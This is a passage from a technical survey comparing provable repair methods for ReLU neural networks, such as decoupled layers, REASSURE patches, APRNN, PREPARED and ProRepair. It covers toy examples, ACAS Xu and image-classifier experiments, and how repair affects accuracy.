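ACAS Xu was harder because the specification that N2,9 violates covers five dimensions and allows either of two pieces of advice. Sotoudeh and Thakur took ten randomly chosen two-dimensional slices that contain violations. A linear program cannot express "or", so at each corner they required whichever piece of advice the original network had ranked higher. The repair took 21 seconds and covers every point on the ten slices, but not the rest of the five-dimensional set. They tested 5,466 counterexamples from elsewhere in that set, and 290 remained.

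Sotoudeh and Thakur contrast these 21 seconds with the several days that Goldberger and colleagues spent on the same network. The comparison favors the newer method, because Goldberger and colleagues were trying to prove the full five-dimensional specification. The successful repair also changed only the last layer, which leaves the hidden units of the two channels identical, so the result is equivalent to an ordinary network with new output weights. The progress on this network therefore came from using the corners, not from decoupling.

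### What the solver can rule out

If no change to the chosen layer can satisfy the inequalities, the solver can prove it.

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested this on SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 parameters, which they cut down to nine classes. The repair list came from a collection of photographs that image classifiers often get wrong, and the network labelled only 18.6% of them correctly. They tried to repair each of ten layers separately. With 100, 200 or 400 images, every layer could be repaired. The full list of 752 images produced about 6,000 inequalities. With these, the solver repaired seven layers in 6 to 58 minutes each, ran out of time on one, and proved that the other two could not be repaired.

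These proofs show only that no change to that layer of the value channel works. An ordinary edit to the same layer can also move borders, which sometimes makes a repair possible. Tao and colleagues give an example with one input and one output. The output must be at most 0.4 at 2.5, at least 0.5 at 3, and at most 0.5 at 3.5. All three inputs lie in the same linear region. A decoupled repair keeps the output linear there, so the output at 3 is the average of the other two, at most 0.45, and the solver correctly reports that no decoupled repair exists. An ordinary network can meet all three requirements by moving a border to lie between these inputs, so that the output bends.

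For the ACAS Xu network N2,9, the solver rejected every layer except the last, but it was checking the stricter version of the specification, which requires one particular piece of advice at each corner. The rejected layers might still contain a repair under the looser version, which allows either piece of advice.

### What decoupling costs

An ordinary ReLU network is continuous because a unit's output is zero at the moment it switches on. In a decoupled network, the value unit's total need not be zero at that moment, so the output can jump.

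The first repair in the table shows this. The second unit switches on at (0.5, 1). Just to the left of that point the unit is off and the output is 1.5, as before. Just to the right the unit is on and the output is 0.75. Both values are allowed, so the repair satisfies the specification, but an arbitrarily small change in the input halves the output. The solver's smaller repair also causes a jump, from 1.5 to 1.125. Only one change to this unit's value channel repairs the network without a jump, and it cancels the unit completely. It requires a total weight change of 3, twice that of the smallest repair, so a solver that minimises weight changes won't choose it.

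Fu and Li criticise decoupled networks for this loss of continuity. If a controller has noisy sensors, two readings of the same situation can lead to clearly different outputs. The discontinuity also makes it difficult to convert the repaired network back into an ordinary one, and Sotoudeh and Thakur list this conversion as future work. ReLU networks are continuous, so any conversion would have to change the function near the border while keeping the specification satisfied.

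A simple implementation of a decoupled network doubles the size of the original, but storing the original and the one changed layer is enough. The repaired network still runs more slowly because the value channel needs its own calculations. Tao and colleagues measured 0.35 seconds for 10,000 digit images, compared with 0.2 seconds for the original.

Memory is a tighter limit during the repair. The Jacobians have an entry for every combination of image, output and weight. For 50 images, 1,000 labels and a layer with a million weights, that would be 50 billion entries. Tao and colleagues ran their own version of the method with 50 images on two classifiers, with 60 and 144 million parameters, and it ran out of memory on both.

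The smallest repair also tends to leave some outputs exactly on the limit, as both repairs in the table do at (1, 1). The linear program works with real numbers, and rounding the new weights for storage can push such an output over the limit. Wurm points out that repair with real-valued weights and repair with a finite set of storable weights are in different complexity classes, and argues that developers should state which problem their tool solves. Adding a small safety margin to the linear program's constraints would reduce the risk in practice.

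Finally, the linear program can protect the correct inputs on its list, but it minimises the change in the weights, and even a small change can alter the output over a large area. Both repairs in the table change the output almost everywhere the second unit is on. This region covers three quarters of the square, although only a sixth of the square was faulty.

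## Can a fix be confined to the faulty inputs?

Almost every repair described so far changes existing weights, and each weight affects many inputs that were never faulty. Fu and Li's method, REASSURE, leaves the original network unchanged and adds a small second network, called a patch network, whose output is zero except in and very near the linear region that contains the counterexample. The repaired output is the sum of the two networks' outputs.

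### Building a patch

REASSURE builds a patch in four steps:

1. Run the network on the counterexample and record which units are on. Each hidden unit then gives one linear inequality, and together the inequalities describe the region.
2. Find a correction p, a linear function plus a constant, that makes every output in the region allowed. Choose the one whose largest value over the region, ignoring sign, is smallest.
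3. Build a support network g that outputs 1 inside the region and falls to 0 just outside it.
4. Combine p and g into a patch h and add it to the original network.

In the toy network, both units are on at the counterexample (0.9, 0.9), so the region is A, where x1 + 2·x2 − 1 ≥ 0 and 2·x1 − x2 ≥ 0. One solution to step 2 is p = 0.5 − 0.5·x1 − x2. It equals −1 at (1, 1), where the output has to fall from 3 to 2, so no correction can have a smaller maximum. The repaired output in A is 2.5·x1 − 0.5. Since x1 runs from 0.2 to 1 in A, this stays between 0 and 2. (Fu and Li print a different correction for this example, but it would give −0.3 at (0.2, 0.4).)

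Step 2 is a linear program. It could be set up by listing the region's corners, as the decoupled repair does, but a region can have exponentially many. Fu and Li instead have the solver combine the region's inequalities into a proof that the limits hold. In A, multiplying x1 ≤ 1 by 2.5 proves that 2.5·x1 − 0.5 is at most 2. Adding half of x1 + 2·x2 ≥ 1 to 2·x1 − x2 ≥ 0 gives 2.5·x1 ≥ 0.5, which proves the lower limit of 0. The solver solves for the correction and the multipliers at the same time, and the problem stays linear.

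The support network uses two ReLUs for each inequality z ≥ 0:

s = ReLU(γ·z + 1) − ReLU(γ·z)

This is 1 when z is zero or more, 0 when z is −1/γ or less, and a straight ramp in between. Region A has two such inequalities, apart from the edges of the square, so its support network is g = ReLU(s1 + s2 − 1). The patch is then

h = ReLU(p + K·g − K) − ReLU(−p + K·g − K)

where K is the largest size p reaches anywhere in the input set, which is 1 here. Inside A, g is 1 and h equals p. Where g is 0, neither ReLU receives a positive number, so h is 0.

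The counterexample loop repaired this network by lowering the output weight w1 to 0.5. This change gives exactly the same outputs in A but different ones elsewhere. The patch below uses γ = 10, as Fu and Li do in their example.

| Input | Original output | With w1 lowered to 0.5 | With the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (0.45, 1) | 1.45 | 0.725 | 1.45 |
| (0.48, 1) | 1.48 | 0.74 | 1.14 |
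| (0.5, 1) | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| (0.9, 0.9) | 2.6 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The patch changes the output only in the linear region A and a thin strip next to it, about 56% of the square, whereas lowering w1 changes it in three quarters of the square. Most inputs in A were already correct, so the fix is not confined to the faulty inputs. For example, the patch halves the output at (0.5, 1), which was correct.

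The patched network is continuous, unlike a decoupled one, but it can be very steep. Along the top edge, the output falls from about 1.46 to 0.75 as x1 goes from 0.463 to 0.5. A larger γ makes the strip thinner and the drop steeper. For a controller with noisy sensors, such a steep drop may be little better than a discontinuity.

### Combining patches

Each support network extends slightly past the edge of its own region. If two neighbouring regions both need a patch, simply adding the patches would apply both corrections on their shared border. For example, if one region needs a correction of −1 there and the other −0.8, the sum of −1.8 could push the output below the lower limit.

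Fu and Li avoid this by ordering the regions. They apply the first region's correction to all the faulty regions together, then apply the difference between the second and first corrections to every region except the first, and so on. The earlier corrections cancel, so each region ends up with its own. On the shared border above, the total is −1 + 0.2 = −0.8, which is the later region's correction.

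### What REASSURE guarantees

Fu and Li prove several properties for specifications made up of whole linear regions with one convex set of allowed outputs:

- Soundness: the repaired network satisfies the specification.
- Completeness: a patch always exists. The original network is linear in the region, so some correction can always turn its output there into a single allowed value.
- Locality: regions that don't touch a patched region keep exactly the same outputs.
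- Limited side effects: a neighbouring region that was correct stays correct, although its outputs may change.
- Minimality: no other repair that is linear on the patched region has a smaller largest change.

The last three hold only if γ is large enough. Fu and Li prove that a large enough value exists but leave finding one to future work, so a developer should still run a verifier on the repaired network.

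REASSURE's guarantees were tested on a simplified ACAS Xu network with three inputs. The network should advise "strong right" when an intruder is near and approaching from the left, but it broke this rule in 87 linear regions. REASSURE repaired all 87 in about 2.5 seconds. The mirror-image rule for intruders from the right held in 79 regions before the repair, and it still held in all of them afterward. Decoupled repairs of the last layer broke that rule in up to 66% of these regions.

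A later experiment appears to conflict with locality. Chi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, ran REASSURE on 35 full-sized ACAS Xu networks and found that the repaired networks gave different advice from the originals on 85% of test inputs on average. They don't explain why. Many of those inputs may lie in patched regions, γ may have been too small, or rounding may have distorted the large numbers in the patches.

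Tao and colleagues describe cases where REASSURE returns a wrong network without warning. These include the example from the last section with a single input, where no linear correction can meet the requirements at all three points. REASSURE solves a separate linear program for each point, so it does not detect the conflict. When it combines the patches, it keeps only the later of two corrections that cover the same region.

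Problems can also arise when two input sets with different specifications overlap in one region, or when neighbouring regions have different specifications. The proofs assume the same allowed outputs everywhere, so they don't cover these cases. Repairing images with different labels breaks that assumption too.

### How large the patches get

Tao and colleagues counted the parameters needed to repair one region of a digit classifier with 784 inputs, 200 hidden units and 10 outputs. Each hidden unit's inequality has 785 parameters, one for each pixel plus a constant, and the correction has 785 for each output. With K, the total is 785 × 210 + 1 = 164,851 new parameters, while the whole original network has 89,610.

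Patching 500 regions of a deeper digit classifier increased its size from 150,210 parameters to about 318 million. Running the repaired network on a single image took a minute and 8 gigabytes of graphics memory.

Patches also make later verification harder because they add ReLUs. Patching takes even the toy network from two ReLUs to nine. A counterexample loop that adds a patch in each round would therefore give the verifier a harder problem each time.

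Many of the inequalities may be redundant, and removing them can make a patch much smaller. In the simplified ACAS Xu network, each region started with 125 inequalities, and Fu and Li found that only about three were needed on average. Removing the rest reduced each patch to 66 parameters, but 87 patches still add about 5,700 parameters to a network that had about 3,000. Image networks have far more inputs, so fewer of their inequalities are likely to be redundant.

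Another option is to build the patch from a later layer, which usually has fewer values than the input. Fu and Li did this for an image classifier with about 60 million parameters. The patches added 500,000 parameters on average, about 0.1% of what patches built from the pixels would have needed. But the fix is then local only in that layer's values, and two very different images can have similar values there.

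### Comparison with a lookup table

A much simpler way to fix a list of inputs is to store each one with its correct label and return that label whenever the exact input appears. Tao and colleagues used such a lookup table as a baseline when they repaired three digit classifiers on 100 foggy images. The table and REASSURE both fixed all 100 images without losing accuracy on clean digits, but neither improved accuracy on 9,000 other foggy digits. The table took less than a second to set up, while REASSURE took between 8 minutes and more than 4 hours.

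REASSURE's guarantee is stronger in theory because each patch covers a whole linear region, which contains infinitely many inputs. In a digit classifier, though, these regions are so small that they rarely contain another real image, and they may not even contain slightly changed versions of the same image. Chi and colleagues used REASSURE to patch the region around one adversarial example for each image, then tested other adversarial examples of the same images. On a small digit classifier, the patches corrected at most 11% of them when each pixel could change by up to 0.05, and less than 1% when each could change by up to 0.3. On a convolutional network, the patches corrected about half at 0.05.

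REASSURE also patches only the regions it receives. A verifier that returns one counterexample identifies one region, and REASSURE cannot list the others. Fu and Li used a separate tool to find their 87 regions. Tao and colleagues argue that finding regions this way is impractical for larger networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth.

### Patching whole neighbourhoods

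PatchPro, a method that Chi and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Software Engineering in 2025, patches the specification's input set instead of linear regions. Its main use is local robustness. Given a list of images and an adversarial example for each, it tries to make the classifier robust in the whole box around each image.

PatchPro gives each box its own patch. It compares a new input with the stored images, and if the input lies in one of the boxes, it adds that box's patch to the original network's output. Otherwise, it uses a rule described below. For digits, each patch is a single linear layer from the pixels to the ten label scores. It has about 7,850 parameters, roughly a twentieth of the size of the REASSURE patch calculated above.

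PatchPro trains its patches against a verifier called DeepPoly, which uses the same kind of bounds as branch-and-bound. For each wrong label, DeepPoly calculates an upper bound on how far that label's score can exceed the right label's anywhere in the box. The training loss is the sum of the positive bounds, and training changes only the patch. A loss of zero proves that the network is robust in the box.

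If the loss stays above zero, PatchPro splits the box along the input that most affects the bound and trains again on the pieces. If the loss is still above zero after 25 rounds, it returns the network without a proof.

The toy network shows why splitting helps. If the box is the whole square and the patch p = 0.5 − 0.5·x1 − x2 is now added everywhere, the repaired network meets the specification, with a largest output of exactly 2, but the upper bound on its output is 2.67. Splitting x1 at 0.5 lowers the bound to 1.55 on the left half, which proves the upper limit there. The bound on the right half is still 2.4, so PatchPro would have to keep splitting or adjust the patch.

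Chi and colleagues tested PatchPro on three digit classifiers, with lists of 50 to 1,000 images and pixel changes of up to 0.05, 0.1 or 0.3. It repaired every example in every test, taking 13 seconds to 21 minutes per list. AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, found no adversarial examples in any of the repaired boxes. REASSURE ran out of time or memory on every list of 1,000 images.

They also repaired 35 ACAS Xu networks, again using the over-strict "clear of conflict" rule as the specification. Each repair used one patch as large as the original network and took about 21 seconds on average.

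Larger image classifiers are harder to repair because DeepPoly's bounds become too loose over many layers. For four such networks, PatchPro patches only the last part. It attacks each image many times, records the values that reach the second-to-last layer, and trains the patch on the smallest box that contains them. Other inputs near the image may produce values outside that box, so these repairs are not proven. Chi and colleagues acknowledge this, although in their abstract they promise provable repair on several high-dimensional data sets.

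PatchPro's proofs are also less impressive than they sound, because a lookup table could give the same guarantee. For robustness, the table would store each image's label and return it for any input whose pixels are all within the allowed distance of that image's. This works as long as no input is that close to two images with different labels. PatchPro already checks these distances to choose a patch. Its training loss doesn't penalise large patches, so a patch could add a huge number to the right label's score. Chi and colleagues didn't compare PatchPro with such a table.

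One of their experiments suggests that the patches may work in roughly this way. When they trained one patch for all the images instead of one for each, it fixed only 8% to 18% of the adversarial examples. The data set has ten labels, so a patch that pushed every image towards the same label would fix about 10%.

Unlike a lookup table, PatchPro could also protect images that aren't on its list. For these, it takes the label that the original network predicts and adds every patch trained on images with that label. The same patches then apply to every input in the box around the new image.

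On all four larger classifiers, the repaired network's accuracy under attack on new test images exactly matched the original network's accuracy on clean ones. This would be expected if the patches just strengthen the label predicted for the clean image. But in real use, the classifier may receive only the altered image, and if the original network misclassifies it, PatchPro adds the patches for the wrong label. Chi and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest using a separate method to detect adversarial images and recover their correct labels.

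## Can several layers be edited while the architecture stays the same?

Decoupled networks and patch networks differ in architecture from the original network, and decoupled networks run more slowly while patch networks are harder to verify. If a repair changes only the stored weights and biases, the network runs as fast as before on the same hardware, and the developer can give it straight back to a complete verifier. However, changing a weight can also change which units are on, and this coupling makes such repairs difficult.

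Three recent methods deal with coupling in different ways. APRNN prevents units from switching, PREPARED uses bounds that hold whether or not units switch, and ProRepair trains the early layers until a verifier accepts the result.

### Fixing which units are on

Tao and colleagues explain APRNN with a network that has one input, three hidden units and one output:

f = 0.5·ReLU(−x) − 0.5·ReLU(x − 2) + ReLU(0.5·x) − 0.5

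The specification requires an output between −0.1 and 0.1 at two inputs. The network gives 0.25 at x = −1.5 and −0.25 at x = −0.5, so both inputs are counterexamples. Only the first hidden unit is on at these inputs.

Suppose the repair may change the hidden layer's weights and biases and the output's bias. Write the first unit as ReLU(a·x + b) and the output's bias as c. The output is not linear in a and b, because changing them could turn the unit off. APRNN adds two constraints that prevent this:

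−1.5·a + b ≥ 0

−0.5·a + b ≥ 0

Similar constraints keep the other two units off at both inputs. As long as they all hold, the output is exactly 0.5·(a·x + b) + c, and the specification becomes

−0.1 ≤ −0.75·a + 0.5·b + c ≤ 0.1

−0.1 ≤ −0.25·a + 0.5·b + c ≤ 0.1

All the constraints are now linear, so a linear program can find the smallest change. The two outputs differ by half the absolute value of a, and the specification allows a difference of at most 0.2, so a must change from −1 to −0.4. If b stays at 0, c must then change from −0.5 to −0.2. The repaired outputs are 0.1 and −0.1, exactly on the limits.

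The new bias also raises the output by 0.3 at every positive input, where the output was already correct. For example, the output at x = 4 goes from 0.5 to 0.8. APRNN is designed to limit such side effects by minimising changes to both the weights and the outputs at the listed inputs, but it does not control the outputs at other inputs.

In a deeper network, APRNN adds an on or off constraint for every unit from the edited layer onwards. As in a decoupled repair, each linear program can change the weights of only one layer. But it can also change the biases of all later layers, because biases are only added, so the constraints stay linear.

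The linear program can fail even when a repair exists, because the repair may require a unit to switch. The example on which decoupled repair failed uses this network and requires outputs of at most 0.4 at x = 2.5, at least 0.5 at x = 3 and at most 0.5 at x = 3.5.

APRNN gets around this by letting the developer name a reference point for each input on the list. The input must then take on that point's activation pattern. Tao and colleagues give 2.5 the pattern of 1.5, where the second unit is off, so the unit has to switch on somewhere between 2.5 and 3 instead of at 2. One solution lowers the unit's bias from −2 to −2.7 and the output's bias from −0.5 to −0.85, which gives outputs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5. But the developer has to guess a suitable pattern, and trying them all would take exponential time.

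APRNN also works for some activation functions that are partly curved. For example, Hardswish is zero below −3, equals its input above 3, and curves in between. APRNN forces each unit onto one of the two straight pieces, which can require a large change if the unit's input was in the curved part.

### From corners to a whole region

If the specification also requires the output to lie between 0 and 0.4 for every x from 1.5 to 3, repairing the network only at the two endpoints is not enough. Tao and colleagues show a repair that gives about 0.35 at x = 1.5 and 0.4 at x = 3, but 0.532 at x = 2. The second unit switches on at x = 2, so the output rises until then and falls afterwards.

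APRNN therefore works in two steps:

1. Change the hidden layer so that no unit switches inside the interval. The second unit becomes ReLU(0.75·x − 2.25), which stays off until x = 3.
2. Change the output layer so that the outputs at the two ends are allowed. They become 0.1 and 0.4.

The repaired network is linear between 1.5 and 3, so all its outputs there lie between 0.1 and 0.4. In deeper networks, APRNN can change weights in several layers by repeating step 1 for one group of layers after another.

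The same argument works in more dimensions. If every corner of a flat-sided shape has the same activation pattern, so does every point inside it, and the network is linear on the whole shape. Checking corners is then enough, as in a decoupled repair, but APRNN needs only the corners of the shape itself, not those of every linear region that overlaps it.

The number of corners still limits the method, because a box in d dimensions has 2^d of them. Tao and colleagues measured the effect on a small digit classifier by letting d pixels of an image change by up to 0.1 each. With 16 pixels there were 65,536 corners, and the repair took 13,193 seconds. A box that covers all 784 pixels has 2^784 corners, a 237-digit number, so APRNN cannot prove ordinary local robustness for images.

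APRNN can repair a network over a shape in 784 dimensions if the shape has few corners. Tao and colleagues took five foggy images of the digit 8 and rotated each one to seven angles between −30 and 30 degrees. Each set of seven images forms the corners of one shape, and APRNN took 59 seconds to make the network label everything in the five shapes as an 8. The points inside these shapes are blends of the rotated images, like multiple exposures of a photograph. A clean image of an 8 rotated by 5 degrees is generally not such a blend, so the proof doesn't cover it.

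### Repairing N2,9 on five specifications

ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, which suits APRNN much better. Tao and colleagues repaired N2,9 for all five specifications that apply to it. Reluplex had found that the original network violated one of these, and no earlier repair had been proved to satisfy that specification on its whole input set.

They first divided the specifications' input sets into small boxes. Forcing the network to be linear on a whole box is a strong requirement, so they cut each box into 120 simplices. A simplex is the higher-dimensional version of a triangle, and in five dimensions it has 6 corners, compared with 32 for a box. APRNN then took 102 seconds to find new weights and biases that satisfy all five specifications on all 27,600 simplices.

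Tao and colleagues call the repaired network provably safe, which is true only for these five specifications. They don't report how often its advice differs from the original network's on other inputs, or whether they checked the result with a separate verifier. Such a check would be a useful test for rounding errors in the linear program, and it should be quick because the repaired network is an ordinary ReLU network of the same size as the original.

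### Bounds that depend on the new weights

PREPARED avoids corners altogether. Tao and Thakur (2024), in *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks Using Parametric Linear Relaxation*, start from the way verifiers calculate a range for each unit over the whole input set. A verifier knows the weights, so its ranges are plain numbers. In PREPARED the new weights are unknown, so the ends of each range are unknowns too, tied to the weights by linear constraints:

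1. In the first edited layer, suppose an input x lies between l and u and has an unknown weight w. The product x·w can't exceed the larger of l·w and u·w. PREPARED adds an unknown v with v ≥ l·w and v ≥ u·w, which makes v a valid upper limit whatever w turns out to be. Adding up these limits and the bias gives an upper limit on the unit's total. Lower limits work the same way.
2. For a ReLU, the upper limit on the output must be at least zero and at least the upper limit on the total. The lower limit is the total's lower limit multiplied by a fixed number between 0 and 1.
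3. In later layers, the ranges already contain unknowns. PREPARED keeps the weights there fixed and changes only the biases, so that no two unknowns multiply.
4. The limits on the final outputs must satisfy the specification. A linear program finds the smallest change that achieves this.

Units can switch on or off anywhere in the input set, and the linear program grows only polynomially with the size of the network. However, each unit has its own separate limits, which don't capture cases where two units are never large at the same time.

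The two-input toy network shows the drawback of this. Over the unit square, each hidden unit's total is at most 2, so PREPARED's upper limit on the output is 4, although the true maximum is 3. To bring this limit down to 2, the most the specification allows, the changes to the weights and biases must add up to at least 2 (taking the fixed number in step 2 as zero). One solution lowers both hidden biases by 1, which reduces the true maximum to 1. Lowering only the first unit's bias by 1 would have been enough, since the true maximum would be exactly 2, but PREPARED's upper limit would still be 3.

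PREPARED can also edit only the last few layers. An ordinary verifier then computes the ranges of the values that enter the first edited layer. For a specification that contains "or", such as one that allows either of two pieces of advice, PREPARED needs a solver with on/off variables and loses its polynomial time guarantee.

Tao and Thakur tested PREPARED on 12 of the 15 benchmarks from the 2022 verification competition. They found 423 cases where a network broke a specification, and gave each repair method 600 seconds per case. PREPARED repaired all 423, each within 45 seconds. They compared it with two loops that search for counterexamples, edit the network and call the verifier α,β-CROWN when the search finds nothing more. The loop using DL2, which trains with the specification in the loss, repaired 185, and the loop using APRNN repaired 117.

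Another experiment tested whether each method could make a network satisfy all of its specifications at once, with an hour for each of 66 networks. PREPARED succeeded on 62, the APRNN loop on 48 and the DL2 loop on 45.

These success rates don't show whether the repaired networks are still useful. Tao and Thakur could not measure the networks' accuracy because the competition doesn't supply data for it. Accuracy may well suffer, because the loose limits push PREPARED towards larger changes than necessary. They did measure accuracy on a few image and text classifiers, where the losses were fairly small.

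### Moving features into a safe box

In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that provable repairs usually edit the wrong layers. APRNN and decoupled repair mostly change the last few layers, which can disturb how the network classifies every input. Their method, ProRepair, keeps the last layers fixed and changes the earlier ones. The values that the earlier layers pass to the last layers are called features.

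To repair one faulty input, ProRepair first looks for features that would give an allowed output:

1. Run the early layers on the input and draw a small box around its features.
2. Use a verifier to bound the outputs that the late layers can produce from anywhere in the box. If all of them are allowed, stop.
3. Otherwise, move the centre of the box to the point in it where the bounds look best, and go back to step 2.

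ProRepair then trains the early layers to bring the input's features close to the centre of the final box. Any features inside the box give an allowed output. The target is the centre because the distance to the edge shrinks towards zero as the features approach it, so training on that distance could stall just outside the box.

In the toy network, the two hidden units are the early part and their sum is the late part. At the counterexample (1, 1), the features are 2 and 1. With a box that extends 0.1 in each direction, each move lowers both centre values by 0.1. After six moves the centre is (1.4, 0.4), and no point in the box has a sum above 2. Lowering both hidden biases by 0.6 would give (1, 1) these features. It would also happen to repair the whole square, because the largest output would be 1.8. But it would change some correct outputs too. For example, the output at (0, 1) would fall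 from 1 to 0.4.

Repairing a region adds a loop around this procedure. ProRepair computes a linear bound over the whole input set and takes the input where the bound is worst. If that input breaks the specification, it becomes a counterexample for the next repair. If the proof still fails after the repair, ProRepair cuts the input set in half and handles each half separately. It cuts along the input dimension with the largest product of range and influence on the unproved constraints. The loop ends when the verifier has proved every piece, or fails once there are more than 10,000 pieces.

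ProRepair is therefore closer to the counterexample loops than to APRNN or PREPARED. Its proof comes from the verifier at the end, and if ProRepair fails, a repair may still exist.

### How ProRepair compares with APRNN

Ma and colleagues tested ProRepair and APRNN on 36 ACAS Xu networks that broke the "clear of conflict" specification for slow, distant intruders. ProRepair fixed all 36, taking 0.9 to 21 seconds each. APRNN fixed eight, taking about 20 to 26 seconds each. When ProRepair cut along the widest input instead of using its own rule for choosing where to cut, it fixed 34 networks and took longer on average.

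The networks on which APRNN failed in this test include N2,9, which ProRepair repaired in 7.8 seconds. Tao and colleagues did repair N2,9 with APRNN, but they used 27,600 simplices for their five specifications, whereas Ma and colleagues describe dividing the input set into more than 500 pieces for APRNN. These results don't conflict, because the network has to be linear only on each piece, so a finer division gives APRNN more freedom.

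Ma and colleagues also state a stricter specification than Katz and colleagues did. They write that "clear of conflict" must have the lowest score, not just avoid the highest, which would force the network to advise no turn on all these inputs. If they tested that version, it was much harder to satisfy. If the difference is a misprint, the 36 violations are of a kind that Katz and colleagues had judged acceptable. Either way, the result is good evidence that ProRepair can meet a demanding specification, but not that it removed dangerous behaviour.

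ProRepair also handles more input dimensions than APRNN. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, ProRepair succeeded in 41 of 50 attempts when 160 input values could vary, while APRNN failed in all 20 attempts with 10 varying values. ProRepair's success depends heavily on the verifier's precision. It failed all 50 attempts when simple interval bounds replaced the linear ones.

When Ma and colleagues let all 784 pixels of a digit image vary, ProRepair succeeded in 49 of 50 cases, but each pixel could change by only 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about a quarter of one brightness step in an 8-bit image, so the allowed range contains no other 8-bit image.

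Ma and colleagues leave fairness to future work, but ProF, the tool from *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, already covers it. ProGrad, the tool from *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and Thakur, 2025), extends weight editing to enforce limits on a network's gradients, which measure how its output responds to changes in the input.

### Guarantees and costs compared

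All of these methods can prove that the repaired network meets the specification on the inputs they cover. They differ in which inputs they cover and in what we can learn from a failed repair. The times in the table come from different tests and machines, so they are only a rough guide. The foggy-digit times come from Tao and colleagues' comparison on three classifiers.

| Method | Input sets it can repair | What a failure shows | Activation functions | Parameters added | Time to repair |
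|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled layers (Sotoudeh and Thakur) | points, lines and planes | no change to that layer's value channel works | any for points, piecewise linear for regions | a second copy of the edited layer | 11 to 187 seconds for the foggy digits |
| REASSURE patches (Fu and Li) | linear regions that the developer lists | it can return a wrong network without warning if specifications conflict | piecewise linear | 164,851 per region on a small digit classifier | 8 minutes to over 4 hours for the foggy digits |
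| PatchPro patches (Chi and colleagues) | boxes around listed images | nothing | those its verifier can bound | about 7,850 per box for digits | 13 seconds to 21 minutes for 50 to 1,000 digits |
| APRNN (Tao and colleagues) | shapes with few corners, including boxes of up to about 16 dimensions | no repair exists with the chosen layers and activation patterns | those with straight pieces, such as ReLU and Hardswish | none | 5 to 372 seconds for the foggy digits |
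| PREPARED (Tao and Thakur) | boxes and other flat-sided sets | nothing | ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and ELU | none | at most 45 seconds per competition specification |
| ProRepair (Ma and colleagues) | points and boxes | nothing | those its verifier can bound, including GELU and tanh | none | 0.9 to 21 seconds per ACAS Xu network |

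## Do repaired networks keep their accuracy?

Repaired networks lose from zero to more than 90 percentage points of accuracy on inputs outside the specification. Some of this variation comes from the repair methods, but much of it comes from how researchers set up and scored their tests.

| Repair | Tested by | Method | Points lost on ordinary inputs | Points gained on similar faulty inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
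| SqueezeNet, 100 to 752 hard photographs | Sotoudeh and Thakur | decoupled layers (best layer) | 1.1 to 5.3 | not measured |
| | | fine-tuning | 8.2 to 15.4 | not measured |
| Digit classifier, 50 watermarks | Fu and Li | last-layer edit | 92.0 | not measured |
| | | REASSURE patches | 0 | not measured |
| HCAS aircraft network, 87 regions | Fu and Li | decoupled layers (first layer) | 12.3 | not measured |
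| | | REASSURE patches | 0.1 | not measured |
| Digit classifier, 100 foggy digits | Tao and colleagues | APRNN | 1.3 | 31.5 |
| | | decoupled layers | 2.1 | 23.3 |
| | | REASSURE patches | 0 | 0 |
| | | lookup table | 0 | 0 |
| Digit classifier with GELU units, 100 foggy digits | Tao and colleagues | APRNN | 42.2 | 13.8 |
| Image classifier with a backdoor | Ma and colleagues | APRNN | about 40 | not given |
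| | | ProRepair | 1.5 | not given |

The watermark edits did the most damage. The digit classifier's accuracy fell from 96.8% before the repair to 87.5% with one watermark removed, 57.1% with five removed and 4.8% with fifty removed, which is worse than guessing. Fu and Li could not run Goldberger and colleagues' code, so they tested the edited networks published with it. The edits for the longer lists of watermarks probably came from the linear program that limits only the largest change to any single weight, which lets all 1,500 weights in the layer change by that amount without penalty.

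HCAS, the simplified collision-avoidance network, lost 12.3 points of accuracy although decoupled repair changed its outputs by only 0.0014 on average, on a scale where the largest possible change is 1. Presumably its five scores are often so close together that a tiny shift changes which advice the network gives.

GELU is a smooth activation function, so APRNN has to force each unit onto a nearly straight part of the curve. The GELU network lost 0.05 points of accuracy when APRNN repaired one foggy digit, 13.2 when it repaired ten, and 42.2 when it repaired a hundred. A network with Hardswish units lost 25.3 points after a repair on a hundred digits, but gained 25.4 on other foggy digits. Tao and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

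### Repaired images inside the test set

Fu and Li also repaired a digit classifier that scored 98.0% on the 10,000 test digits of MNIST. They took the misclassified digits to repair from that same test set, then measured accuracy on the whole set. After 100 repairs with REASSURE, accuracy rose to 99.0%. The 100 repaired digits are 1% of the test set, so they account for the whole rise.

The same overlap makes the rival methods look better than they were. Before the repair, the network was right on 9,800 of the 9,900 digits that nobody repaired, or 99.0%. This is what happened to those 9,900 digits:

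| Method, 100 repaired digits | Reported accuracy | Reported loss | Loss on the other 9,900 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| REASSURE | 99.0% | gain of 1.0 | 0 |
| Retraining on all the data | 99.0% | gain of 1.0 | 0 |
| Decoupled layers | 96.1% | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 81.9% | 16.1 | 17.3 |

The order of the methods stays the same, but none of them improved the classifier on digits outside the list.

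Tao and colleagues avoid most of this problem by testing on foggy digits that were not on the list. Their clean test set still contains the clean originals of the 100 foggy digits they repaired, but these are only 1% of that set, and the network probably classified most of them correctly before the repair.

### The best of ten layers

Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired each of ten SqueezeNet layers separately. In their main results they reported the repair that lost the least accuracy, and in the appendix they also gave the one that lost the most.

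| Photographs repaired | Best layer | Worst layer | Fine-tuning, two settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 | 39.0 | 8.2 and 10.2 |
| 200 | 1.1 | 40.8 | 9.6 and 9.6 |
| 400 | 5.1 | 51.4 | 11.1 and 13.8 |
| 752 | 5.3 | 58.8 | 13.4 and 15.4 |

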